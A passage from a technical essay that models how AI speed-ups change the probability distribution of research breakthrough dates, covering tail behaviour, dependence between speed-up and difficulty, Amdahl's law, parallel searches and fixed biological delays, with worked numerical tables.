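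Research can also contain fixed delays and steps that allow only one attempt, and *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* adds both to the hard-steps model. A fixed delay leaves less time for the other steps. A one-attempt step with a 50% chance of success halves the probability of a breakthrough at every date, with or without AI, so it doesn't change E[S^k].

Delays can rule out very early success. If humans need at least m years and the speed-up is at most s, the breakthrough cannot come before year m/s. With a minimum of four years and a largest speed-up of five, the earliest possible date is just under ten months away. Until year 2, only the fivefold speed-up can produce a success. In Lawley's more general model, each step can have its own minimum duration, and m is at least the smallest total of these minimums along any route. The earliest date is later than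 m/s if AI cannot speed up some of that work.

The lognormal has no minimum, but its early tail is thinner than any power of t, so no finite k describes it, and AI's proportional effect grows without limit as t approaches zero. In the example, the chance of a breakthrough within one year rises about 7,000-fold, from three in ten million to 0.2%. Nearly all of that 0.2% comes from multiplying a 20% chance of a fivefold speed-up by a 1% chance that humans alone would succeed within five years. Such large ratios are not by themselves a reason for alarm, because they are largest where the human probability is smallest.

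A tail of this kind can come from a mechanism as well as from a convenient choice of distribution. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, an intelligence explosion requires an unending series of improvements, each of which tends to come faster than the one before, so no finite number of steps is enough. Li, Gao and colleagues show that the early tail has a leading term of lognormal type. For illustration, they also calculate the chance of an explosion within 12 months for improvements of different sizes, keeping the initial average pace on the logarithmic scale the same:

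| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Mean wait | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 19.6% |

The version with the longest mean wait has the highest chance of an explosion within a year. A little luck is enough for a very early date when there are only a few large improvements, but luck averages out over thousands of small ones. This is relevant to any human time T_H, because a forecaster who knows only its average knows little about the chance of a very early breakthrough.

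### When the speed-up has the heavier tail

So far we have assumed that very large speed-ups are rare enough for E[S^k] to be finite. Suppose instead that the probability of a speed-up above s falls only as s^(−a), where a is smaller than k. Then E[S^k] is infinite, and for small t the probability that T_A is below t scales as t^a rather than t^k. Very early breakthroughs then come mainly from ordinary human times divided by very large speed-ups.

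Suppose T_H is still lognormal and the speed-up S is the earlier one with no maximum, which exceeds s with probability 1/s. For small t, the chance of arrival by date t is then approximately t × E[1/T_H], which is about 6% for one year and 0.5% for one month. The one-month figure relies on speed-ups in the hundreds, since shortening 20 years to one month takes a speed-up of 240. A forecaster who doesn't believe in speed-ups that large should put a maximum on S before using the model for near dates. The maximum barely affects the expected time, but it almost entirely determines the chance of arrival by those dates.

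In the borderline case, a equals k. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) includes the theorem that if two independent variables have tails with the same exponent, the tail of their product also has that exponent. For pure power laws, the chance of early arrival gains an extra factor proportional to log(1/t), so AI's proportional effect still grows without limit as t approaches zero, but very slowly. *Asymptotics of randomly weighted sums without moment conditions of random weights* (2026) covers a related case in which the average corresponding to E[S^k] may be infinite.

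### The late tail

At late dates, much depends on how fast the chance of a long human time falls. Suppose that for large t the chance that T_H exceeds t falls as t^(−α), possibly with a correction that varies more slowly than any power. A result known as Breiman's lemma then gives the tail of T_A:

P(T_A > t) ≈ E[S^(−α)] × P(T_H > t)

AI shrinks the late tail by a constant factor but does not change its exponent. For example, if without AI the chance that the breakthrough still hasn't happened halves when the waiting time doubles, the same is true with AI.

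Breiman stated the lemma for exponents between 0 and 1, and Cline and Samorodnitsky later gave the complete version (Cui and Wang, 2024, *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector*). It concerns a heavy-tailed variable multiplied by an independent positive one, and it requires the second variable to have a finite moment of an order slightly above α. In the speed-up model the second variable is 1/S, which is never more than one, so all its positive moments are finite and the condition always holds. Insurers use the lemma for a loss multiplied by a random discount, and the speed-up model similarly multiplies a long wait by 1/S.

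The proof starts like the one above for early arrival, by fixing one factor, finding the tail probability of the other, and averaging over the first. *Tail indices for AX+B recursion with triangular matrices* (2018) uses this step to prove a version that requires only an upper limit on the heavy tail. In the earlier result, AI turned a human tail of 10/t into one of 5.9/t, so a forecaster who is confident only that the human tail is no heavier than 10/t can still conclude that the tail with AI is no heavier than 5.9/t.

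The constant depends on the exponent:

| Exponent α of the human tail | Share of the late tail that remains with AI | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 66% |
| 1 | 59% | 43% |
| 2 | 43% | 19% |
| 3 | 36% | 8% |

AI reduces the chance of a very late breakthrough less when the distribution of waiting times has a heavier tail. If AI makes the wait five times shorter, the breakthrough takes more than, say, 100 years only if it would have taken more than 500 years without AI. When a wait of more than 500 years is almost as likely as one of more than 100, the speed-up makes little difference. It doesn't reduce the chance that humans would never reach the breakthrough at all, because dividing an infinite wait by five still leaves an infinite wait.

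For lighter tails, the remaining share approaches the probability that AI makes no difference. It can't go lower, because independence gives

P(T_A > t) ≥ P(S = 1) × P(T_H > t)

at every date. With the example's lognormal, the chance of waiting beyond year 40 is 34% of what it would be without AI. This falls to 32% at year 60 and 31% at year 100, close to the limit of 30%. The plug-in estimate has no such limit, and at year 40 it is already too low by a factor of almost eight.

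A power-law tail arises naturally from not knowing how hard a problem is. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models the arrival of transformative AI as a series of monthly trials. Both the number of breakthroughs required and the monthly chance of success are uncertain, and the chance of success follows a beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1. The model also assigns some probability to transformative AI never arriving. For any fixed positive chance of success, the probability of a long wait falls exponentially with its length. Averaging over chances arbitrarily close to zero turns this into a power law if the trials can continue indefinitely. Evidence that the problem is tractable could remove much of this tail.

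The power law can also be a good approximation within five to ten years. With the uncertain growth exponent in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the chance of waiting more than t months approaches 8.67/t as t grows. This formula gives 14.5% at five years and 7.2% at ten, close to the results of the full calculation.

The constant E[S^(−α)] applies when very long human times are equally common at every value of S. Cui and Wang extend the lemma to cases where such times are more common at some values of S than at others. The exponent stays the same, but the constant gives more weight to the speed-ups that tend to occur with long human times.

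## What if the speed-up depends on how hard the problem is?

Most of the exact results so far assume that the speed-up S is independent of T_H, which few people would believe about real research. Dropping this assumption doesn't change the direction of AI's effect, which follows from S being at least one, but it can greatly change the effect's size.

T_A is T_H multiplied by 1/S. The covariance of two variables is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so

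E[T_A] = E[T_H] × E[1/S] + Cov(T_H, 1/S)

The first term is the answer if T_H and S are independent. If problems that would take humans longer tend to get smaller speed-ups, 1/S tends to be large when T_H is large, so the covariance is positive and AI saves less time on average than the independence formula implies. If AI speeds up those problems the most, the covariance is negative and AI saves more.

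### Why the covariance could have either sign

A problem can take humans a long time for several reasons, and AI's usefulness depends on which one applies.

Some problems are slow because each experiment is slow. If researchers must follow patients for ten years to see whether a drug prevents dementia, faster analysis saves little time. Other problems are slow because data are scarce, which also leaves AI with few examples to learn from. In these cases AI helps least where T_H is longest, so the covariance is positive.

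Other problems are slow because there are many possibilities to search. Chemists may have millions of candidate molecules and time to test only a few hundred a year, so a program that ranks the candidates well could remove most of the wait. A problem may also have a long T_H because few people work on it, in which case AI that can do researchers' work might help more than it would in a crowded field. The covariance is negative in cases like these, where AI speeds up the slower problems more.

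These arguments are based on reasoning about mechanisms, not on measurements. A forecaster who is unsure which kind of difficulty a problem has should also be unsure whether the speed-up increases or decreases with difficulty.

### Two kinds of problem

Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a T_H of 10 years, or hard, with a T_H of 40 years. AI has a 50% chance of quadrupling the pace (S = 4) and otherwise makes no difference (S = 1). The last three rows of this table use the same separate distributions of T_H and S, and differ only in how the two are paired.

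| | Expected time | Arrived within 5 years | Still waiting after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 25 years | 0% | 50% |
| S independent of T_H | 15.6 years | 25% | 25% |
| AI speeds up only the easy problem | 21.3 years | 50% | 50% |
| AI speeds up only the hard problem | 10 years | 0% | 0% |

The expected time falls least when AI speeds up the easy problem, but the chance of early arrival is then largest. Quadrupling the pace cuts the hard problem from 40 years to 10, saving 30 years, and the easy one from 10 years to 2.5, saving 7.5. The expected time therefore falls most when AI speeds up the hard problem, but only the easy problem can finish within five years.

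For pairings between these extremes, the expected time is 10 years plus 22.5 years times the chance of arrival within five years. Each extra ten percentage points in that chance therefore comes with 2.25 more years of expected waiting. In this example, early arrival is more likely if AI mostly helps with the easy problems, so it would be wrong for a forecaster to conclude from such help that there is no hurry to prepare.

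If the covariance is zero, the expected time matches the independence formula, but the probability of a breakthrough by a given date can still differ. Suppose T_H is 10, 25 or 40 years with equal chance, and AI quadruples the pace only on the 25-year problem. The covariance is zero and the expected time is 18.75 years, the same as with an independent one-in-three chance of a quadrupled pace. But the chance of a breakthrough within five years is 0%, compared with 11% under independence.

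### What the separate distributions can tell us

A forecaster may have reasonable beliefs about T_H and about S without knowing how the two are related. The expected time then has a largest and a smallest possible value. In the two-type example, pairing the long time with the large value of 1/S gives the largest, (40 × 1 + 10 × ¼)/2 = 21.25, and the opposite pairing gives the smallest, (40 × ¼ + 10 × 1)/2 = 10. These are the expected times in the last two rows of the table.

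The same swap works for any distributions. If some pair of cases has the longer time matched with the smaller 1/S, exchanging the two values of 1/S raises the mean. The mean is largest when 1/S always rises with T_H, and smallest when 1/S always falls as T_H rises. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (Puccetti and Wang, 2015) traces the version of this result for lists of numbers to a 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, and credits Hoeffding and Fréchet with the underlying limits on joint probabilities, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If two events have probabilities a and b, the probability that both happen is at most the smaller of a and b, and at least the larger of a + b − 1 and zero.

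In the running example, AI helps easy problems the most if the 20% of cases with the shortest human times (under 12.1 years) get the fivefold speed-up and the 30% with the longest (over 27.4 years) get no help. At the opposite extreme, the longest 20% get the fivefold speed-up and the shortest 30% get no help.

| | AI helps easy problems most | Independent | AI helps hard problems most |
|---|---|---|---|
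| Expected time | 17.8 years | 14.1 years | 10.6 years |
| Median | 10.0 years | 10.5 years | 10.3 years |
| Arrived within 3 years | 20% | 7.5% | 0.08% |
| Still waiting after 40 years | 12% | 4.2% | under 0.01% |

So the expected time must lie between 10.6 and 17.8 years, a much narrower range than the 4.8 to 23.9 years that follows from the limits on S alone. The median hardly changes, but the tails change a lot. In the first column, AI makes arrival within three years about 250 times as likely as it would be with humans alone, but doesn't change the chance of waiting more than 40 years. In the last column, AI nearly eliminates the chance of waiting more than 40 years, but doesn't change the chance of arrival within three.

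These two pairings give the largest and smallest expected times, but they need not give the largest and smallest probabilities of a breakthrough by a given date. Bounding that probability is a separate problem. According to Zhang and Richardson (2024), *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, Kolmogorov posed it for the sum of two variables, and Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982. The solution applies to the speed-up model because log T_A is the sum of log T_H and −log S.

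The upper bound takes one step to derive. Pick any speed-up s. If T_H is more than ts and S is at most s, the wait T_H/S is more than t. Arrival by t therefore requires either T_H ≤ ts or S > s, which gives

P(T_A ≤ t) ≤ F_H(ts) + P(S > s)

This holds for every s, so the forecaster can use whichever s gives the lowest figure. For year 3 in the example that is s = 2, and the bound is 2.2% + 20% = 22.2%. A similar argument gives a lower bound. If T_H is at most ts and S is at least s, the breakthrough arrives by t, so

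P(T_A ≤ t) ≥ F_H(ts) + P(S ≥ s) − 1

The best choice here is s = 1, which gives the 0.08% in the table.

The upper bound is 22.2%, slightly above the 20% in the first column. A problem that humans would solve within six years needs only a doubled pace to be solved within three, so a fivefold speed-up is more than it needs. The pairing that reaches the upper bound reserves the fivefold speed-up for problems that would take humans between 6 and 15 years. Zhang and Richardson distinguish bounds that are the best possible at each date separately from bounds that a single joint distribution attains at all dates. A curve drawn through the upper bounds for all dates may therefore not match any possible forecast.

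They also correct an older formula for the lower bound, which *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) reproduces from a 1990 paper. In the notation here, the older formula has P(S > s) where the correct one has P(S ≥ s). The two formulas agree if either variable is continuous, but the difference matters when both take a few separate values. For arrival by year 10 in the two-type example, the older formula gives a minimum of 0%, but the true minimum is 50% because an easy problem is always solved by then.

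### What a wait without success reveals

Even if S and T_H are independent today, they will not stay so. Suppose t years pass and the breakthrough has not come. Under a speed-up of s, that outcome had probability 1 − F_H(ts), so by Bayes' rule

P(S = s | no arrival by t) ∝ P(S = s) × (1 − F_H(ts))

where ∝ means that the right-hand sides need rescaling to sum to one. Large speed-ups lose weight because they would probably have produced the breakthrough already. In the running example:

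| Years without success | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| 10 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 20 | 71% | 29% | 0.3% |

For year 10, the three products are 0.3 × 0.876, 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.2 × 0.063. The last factor is small because a fivefold speed-up would fit 50 years of human work into the decade, and humans alone would have a 94% chance of success in 50 years.

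The wait is also evidence that the problem is hard. After ten years without success, the median of T_H (still counted from the start) rises from 20 years to about 27. A forecaster who began by treating the speed-up and T_H as independent should now believe that large speed-ups go with long human times. If AI gave no speed-up, the problem has remained unsolved through only ten years of human work, and the median T_H is 22 years. If AI doubled the pace, the median is 30 years, and if AI quintupled it, the median is 61, because only a very hard problem could still be unsolved after that much work.

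Ignoring this makes the predicted wait too short. After ten years without a breakthrough, the correct median for the remaining wait is 7.6 years. A forecaster who allowed for the elapsed time within each row but kept the original 30%, 50% and 20% would get 5.5 years.

A longer wait without success also makes it more likely that humans would never have succeeded. If the forecaster gives "never" a 20% chance at the start, that chance rises to 32% after ten years without success and 85% after forty. But this inference depends heavily on the assumed shape of T_H. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, show how badly it can go wrong in medicine, where analysts use a flat stretch at the end of a survival curve to estimate the share of patients who will never relapse. They simulated 5,000 patients whose hazard rose and fell in waves, all of whom would eventually have had the event.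 When follow-up ended during the first lull, a standard model estimated that about 55% never would, and the usual tests supported that estimate. With follow-up until the second lull, the estimate was still 25%. A field that has produced nothing for a decade may likewise be in a lull.

### Frailty

Demographers have studied the same kind of updating since at least 1979, when Vaupel, Manton and Stallard published *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*. In their model, each person has a frailty, a number fixed for life that multiplies their death rate. Frail people tend to die sooner, so the survivors at any age are less frail on average than everyone born in the same year. Vaupel and colleagues concluded that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age.

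Vaupel and Yashin's *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations* gives a formula for how frailty is distributed among survivors. The share of survivors with a given frailty is that group's share at birth times its chance of surviving so far, divided by the whole population's chance of surviving so far. This is the updating rule above, with people in place of a forecaster's possible worlds, survival in place of the problem staying unsolved, and high frailty in place of a large S.

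The correspondence between S and frailty is exact if the human hazard is constant. Otherwise, frailty multiplies the hazard, whereas S compresses time, as in Anderson and Louis's scale-change model. With a constant hazard, the forecaster's chance of a breakthrough in the next month, given none so far, starts at 2.3 times the human rate in the example and falls towards the human rate. It falls because the forecaster becomes surer that AI was never much use on this problem, even though AI is as useful as before.

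The effect would be visible in data on many problems. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1983) points out that finding a given amount of oil took more and more effort over the preceding century, even though geologists were presumably not getting worse. Drillers tend to find the biggest and most accessible fields first. Similarly, if researchers use AI to quickly solve the problems it suits, the rate of breakthroughs on the original list of problems could fall even as the tools improve.

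In Vaupel and Yashin's model, average frailty keeps falling for as long as people are dying and the survivors still differ. Under time compression, the average speed-up also keeps falling in the running example, but it can stop falling if the human time is heavy-tailed. With the earlier distribution, where the chance that T_H exceeds t is 10/t for t of at least ten, the weights on S = 1, 2 and 5 after ten years without success are 51%, 42% and 7%. They stay there however much longer the wait lasts, because the chance of still waiting with a fivefold speed-up remains a fifth of the chance with no speed-up. Further waiting still raises the estimate of T_H, but it provides no more evidence about AI's speed-up.

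### Why arrival dates cannot separate T_H from S

When the breakthrough arrives, its date can change the weights on S, as in an earlier calculation, but only if the forecaster has already settled on a distribution for T_H. Imagine a second forecaster who doubles everything, with a median human time of 40 years and speed-ups of 2, 4 and 10. Doubling both T_H and S leaves T_H/S unchanged, so the two forecasters give the same probability to every possible date, and observing T_A can't show which of them is right. After ten years without success, the first thinks it about 50% likely that AI made no difference, and the second thinks it about 50% likely that AI doubled the pace.

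Observing more breakthroughs would not alone show which forecaster is right. Even if a thousand arrival dates gave us a precise estimate of the distribution of T_A, both forecasters' models would fit it equally well. So would the model of a third forecaster who believes that AI never helps and that T_H has the distribution observed for T_A. When problems share one S, the correlation between their arrival times is some evidence about how uncertain S was, but it doesn't determine the overall scale of S, and a shared surge in funding could produce the same correlation.

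Survival analysts know the problem well. Putter and Andersen restate a standard result that data cannot identify a frailty model when each person has only one event and nothing else is known about them. Recorded characteristics can make the model identifiable if each multiplies a person's hazard by a constant, but the data alone can't distinguish some failures of that assumption from frailty. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* gives an example in which members of one group die at five times the rate of equally frail members of the other. The observed ratio shrinks over time because the frailest members of the high-risk group die first. The curve could look the same if the risk factor's effect actually weakened over time.

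The earlier comparison of waits with and without AI had a similar ambiguity, and the problem is general. *The causal interpretation of acceleration factors* (2024) shows that an effect that is the same for everyone but changes over time cannot be told apart from one that varies between people in unmeasured ways.

Choosing between the first two forecasters requires evidence other than the arrival dates, such as the record of comparable problems before AI or direct measurements of how much faster people work with AI.

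## What if parts of the work cannot be hurried?

Dividing T_H by S shortens every part of a project by the same factor. But AI that reads papers a hundred times faster doesn't make mice age any faster. To allow for this, split the human time into a compressible part C, which AI speeds up, and a fixed part N, which takes as long as ever:

T_H = C + N

T_A = C/S + N

These formulas assume that the parts follow one another, so their times add. If S is at least one, AI still can't delay the breakthrough. But the wait can't be shorter than N, however large S is.

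### Amdahl's law

Let p be the compressible share of the work, C/T_H. Then

T_A = T_H × ((1 − p) + p/S)

The effective speed-up is the factor by which the whole project shortens, T_H/T_A:

effective speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/S)

As S grows, p/S shrinks towards zero, so the effective speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it. If 80% of the work is compressible, speeding up that work fivefold makes the whole project 2.8 times faster, and speeding it up fiftyfold makes the project 4.6 times faster, but no speed-up can make it more than 5 times faster.

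Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, although the paper it comes from contains no equations. *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967) argued against building fast computers out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and this work seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a dedicated machine might halve that share to 20% but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, to about 13%. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. The formula gives similar limits, with a maximum speed-up of 5 for a fixed share of 20% and 7.5 for a share of about 13%.

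*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents. The agents can divide up the routine subtasks, but each novel one has to wait for a person to think. If a quarter of the work is novel, the project can go at most four times faster, however many agents there are. As a counterpoint, the paper offers Gustafson's law, under which agents could take on more routine problems in the same time instead of finishing a fixed problem sooner. Amdahl's law is the relevant one for the date of a particular breakthrough, because the target is fixed. A field's total output could still grow by a much larger factor than the time to that breakthrough shrinks.

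When S is random and independent of C, the expected time is

E[T_A] = E[N] + E[C] × E[1/S]

The harmonic-mean speed-up is therefore still the right average for the expected time, but it applies only to the compressible part.

### A three-year biomedical project

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to estimate how much AI could shorten a laboratory project. (General-purpose AI means systems that can do many different tasks, such as large language models.) In the paper's terms, total research time is compressible time divided by an acceleration factor, plus non-compressible time.

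The factors are based on 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications, found by searching five years of literature up to March 2025. Most were either low (below 3) or high (above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones). At the low end, a robotic chemistry system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, a speed-up of 1.7. At the high end, an AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, a job that human editors say takes 10 to 40 hours.

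Hebenstreit and colleagues used the two clusters to define two levels of AI. "Next-level" AI, which represents current systems as they spread through research, doubles the speed of both cognitive and physical work. "Maximum-level" AI, a future system that needs little supervision, does cognitive work 100 times faster and physical work 25 times faster.

They applied these factors to an imaginary 36-month project, about as long as a PhD. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, of which 3 months are biological time that nobody can shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow. The project would then take this many months:

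| | Physical work at human speed | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at human speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

The project is ten times faster with both kinds of work at the maximum level. The three fixed months are 8% of the original project but 83% of the accelerated one, and with them even infinitely fast AI would make the project only 12 times faster. Making only the cognitive work 100 times faster makes the project three times faster, because a year of laboratory work remains.

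The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are weak. Most of the large factors come from single tasks under favourable conditions, and Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that journals may favour optimistic results. They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to judge the maximum-level factors against a project each had led. All seven who answered for experiment design thought the factor was too high. Seven of eight thought so for running experiments, and seven of eight for generating hypotheses. The researchers found large speed-ups more plausible for ethics approval and for preparing manuscripts. Eight people are too few to settle the numbers, but they doubted the speed-ups for the tasks most likely to delay a discovery.

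The example also includes no fixed time for institutional delays. According to the studies that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and one study found that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours per review in each round. If the 36 months included a 50-day ethics review and a 17-week peer review that AI couldn't shorten, the maximum-level project would take about 9 months rather than 3.6, and the speed-up would be 4 rather than 10. Institutions could shorten these delays by changing their habits, since nothing physical prevents a journal from answering in a day. Peer review also matters less to a forecaster who dates a breakthrough to the day someone makes it.

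### A fixed fifth in the running example

Suppose a fifth of the work in the running example cannot be sped up, whatever T_H turns out to be. The three possible speed-ups of 1, 2 and 5 then become effective speed-ups of 1, 1.67 and 2.78.

| | All work compressible | A fifth of the work fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time | 14.1 years | 16.1 years |
| Median | 10.5 years | 12.7 years |
| Arrived within 3 years | 7.5% | 2.0% |
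| Arrived within 5 years | 19.4% | 9.4% |
| Arrived within 10 years | 47% | 37% |
| Arrived within 20 years | 79% | 74% |
| Still waiting after 40 years | 4.2% | 4.9% |

The expected time rises by only 14%, but the chance of a breakthrough within five years falls by half, and the chance within three years falls by almost three quarters.

Fixed work affects the early dates more than the expected time, for two reasons. First, it reduces the largest speed-ups most. It cuts the fivefold speed-up by 44% and the doubled pace by 17%, and makes no difference where AI gave no speed-up. Second, very early arrival, unlike the expected time, depends mainly on the fivefold speed-up.

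The other reason is that F_H is steep at early dates. With a fivefold speed-up and no fixed work, the first five years contain 25 years of human work, enough for a 64.5% chance of success. With a fifth of the work fixed, they contain the equivalent of 13.9 years, and the chance is 27%. For a breakthrough that needs three steps in sequence, the multiple by which AI raises the chance of very early success falls from 29.3 to 6.9, because it depends on the cube of each effective speed-up.

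Fixed work also limits how much belief in enormous speed-ups can change a forecast. If all the work can be sped up, making the fivefold speed-up infinite raises the chance of arrival within three years to 21%. If a fifth of the work is fixed, the same change raises it to only 6.9%.

These results assume that the fixed part grows in proportion to the whole. If it is instead always four years, perhaps because the final test takes that long, the expected time is 15.8 years, slightly less than before. But the chance of arrival within five years falls from 9.4% to 3.3%, because only one year is left for all the other work, even with a fivefold speed-up. (Human times below four years, which have a probability of about 0.4%, are treated as entirely fixed.)

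A forecaster may think it equally likely that none of the work is fixed or that two fifths of it is. The expected time is then 16.1 years, the same as if one fifth were known to be fixed, because it depends only on the average share. But the chance of arrival within five years is 12%, compared with 9.4% if the share were known. Uncertainty about the fixed share therefore makes early arrival more likely here, much as uncertainty about S does.

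### When several strands must all finish

Work does not always come in sequence. A new vaccine may need both a design and a factory, and different teams can work on them at the same time. If the breakthrough needs every strand to finish, and strand i has human time T_i and speed-up S_i, the slowest one sets the date:

T_A = max(T_i / S_i)

Suppose the design would take humans 20 years and the factory 12, and both proceed in parallel, so the project takes 20 years. If AI makes only the design work five times faster, the design is ready after 4 years but the factory still takes 12, so the project is 1.67 times faster. Speeding up the design by more than 1.67 times saves no more time, whereas under Amdahl's law each further increase would still save a little.

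The project's speed-up always lies between the smallest and the largest S_i. The least accelerated strand doesn't necessarily determine when the project finishes, because it may be short enough to finish first. A forecaster who measures AI's help only on the strand that was slowest without AI can badly misjudge the project's speed-up, since a different strand may be the slowest once AI is in use.

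When times are uncertain, the probability of early arrival is especially sensitive to neglected strands. Suppose there are two strands whose human times are independent, each with the lognormal distribution from the example.

| | Expected time | Arrived within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 31.8 years | 0.01% |
| AI can help with one strand only | 27.1 years | 0.2% |
| AI can help with both, with independent speed-ups | 20.1 years | 3.8% |
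| AI can help with both, with the same speed-up | 18.8 years | 9.1% |

Each speed-up has the usual probabilities of being 1, 2 or 5. In the second row, the breakthrough can come within five years only if humans finish the other strand by then without help, which has a 1% chance of happening. The last two rows differ because an early breakthrough requires both strands to finish early, which is more likely when they share a speed-up.

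Economists have a related debate about whether "weak links" would stop AI from causing explosive growth. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the debate, Jones emphasises that research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion with a model in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, meaning that more of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Davidson and colleagues respond with a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to more tasks fast enough.

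Both waiting-time formulas fit into this debate if each task's speed counts as an input and the project's speed as the output. Amdahl's law then has an elasticity of substitution of one half, and the slowest-strand formula is the extreme case of zero. The disagreement is then mostly about how long a slow task stays slow, so a five-year forecast can treat a bottleneck as fixed more safely than a fifty-year forecast can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes AI research in similar terms, with growth slowing as humans become the limiting factor.

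### Faster work and more attempts

AI can also help by adding researchers who work alongside the existing ones. This is not the same as doing each step faster. Suppose K independent searches look for the same breakthrough, and each alone would have the distribution function F_H. The breakthrough is still missing at date t only if all K have failed, so

P(arrived by t) = 1 − (1 − F_H(t))^K

Compressing time by a factor of K instead gives a success probability of F_H(Kt) by time t. In the running example, one search has a 1.0% chance of success within five years. Five parallel searches raise that to 5.1%, and a guaranteed fivefold compression raises it to 64.5%. It would take about 99 independent searches to match the compression. The expected time to success is 10.8 years with five searches and 4.8 years with the compression.

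Running K independent searches multiplies the hazard (the chance of success per unit of time, given no success so far) by K. This is equivalent to making a single search K times faster, for every K, only if the hazard is constant. If success takes three steps in sequence, running five searches makes very early success about five times as likely, while making one search five times faster makes it 125 times as likely.

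Computer scientists met the same problem with programs that search at random until they find a correct answer. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, derived the formula above for several copies of a program running side by side. They also worked out the case where no copy can finish before a minimum time m, after which the hazard is constant and the mean further wait is w. The expected time then falls by a factor of

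(m + w) / (m + w/K)

With m = 100 and w = 1,000, this factor can never exceed 11. The formula is Amdahl's law again, with m as the fixed part and K in place of S. On three standard problems, predictions from the running times of single copies matched the actual speed-ups well up to 100 processor cores, and to within about 20% up to 256. Research teams are less alike than copies of one program, so a forecast for them would probably be less accurate.

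Pu, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery*, prove a theorem for AI agents that search in parallel branches. They assume that in every round before the discovery, branch j succeeds with a probability of at least λ_j, independently of the other branches given what has happened so far. The chance that all branches fail in one round is then at most the product of the terms (1 − λ_j). Multiplying over t rounds gives

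P(no discovery after t rounds) ≤ [(1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λ_K)]^t ≤ exp(−t × (λ₁ + … + λ_K))

If each branch has λ = 1% per round, the bound on the expected time is 100 rounds with one branch and about 20 with five.

This result follows from the theorem's two assumptions. The first, a minimum success probability in every round, rules out an early period when nobody can succeed. The second, independence, rules out shared mistakes. Pu and colleagues note that if the branches always succeeded or failed together, adding more would give no speed-up. For a breakthrough, T_H is spread out partly because we don't know how hard the problem is, and a hard problem is hard for all five teams. By Jensen's inequality, this dependence makes five searches less likely to succeed by a given date than the independent formula implies. In the running example, the five-year chance would lie between 1.0% and 5.1%.

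In their experiments, Pu and colleagues ran three branches that shared measurements. The system finished a fixed number of evaluations 1.8 times faster on average than a single-branch version, ranging from 1.03 to 2.85 times across six tasks. This speed-up is well short of threefold, and it applies to the time to use up a budget rather than the time to a discovery. When they varied the number of branches but kept the total budget the same, the quality of the results peaked at three branches on one task and hardly changed on another.

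Parallel work can still shorten a project if its pieces don't depend on each other. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a chemistry robot that handled 16 samples at once and ran 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times faster than the half-day per experiment estimated for manual work. If the robot worked in full batches, each batch took about four and a half hours, so most of the gain came from running samples together and around the clock. A project that needs all 688 results, in any order, would finish sooner, but handling 16 samples at once would not have helped if each experiment had depended on the result of the last.

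### Redesigning the work

The calculations so far keep the list of tasks the same and estimate how fast AI gets through it. But AI might also change the list, for example by choosing experiments well enough that researchers need far fewer, or by replacing some with simulations. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left such changes out of their estimates, but they acknowledge that the changes could shorten the three fixed months.

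Some evidence supports this reply. In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) review laboratories in which machine learning selects the experiments and robots carry them out. One of their measures is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a goal, divided by the number a given method needs. They conclude that self-driving labs are valuable across a wide range of materials problems. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an earlier projection that attributes a factor of 5 to 20 to this kind of selection, separate from any gain from faster robots.

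Redesign adds a second factor to the model. If AI divides the fixed part by r,

T_A = C/S + N/r

and the largest possible effective speed-up rises from 1/(1 − p) to r/(1 − p). Suppose that AI halves the fixed fifth in the running example whenever it helps at all. The expected time falls from 16.1 to 14.4 years and the chance of arrival within five years rises from 9.4% to 16%, which undoes most of the damage from the fixed work.

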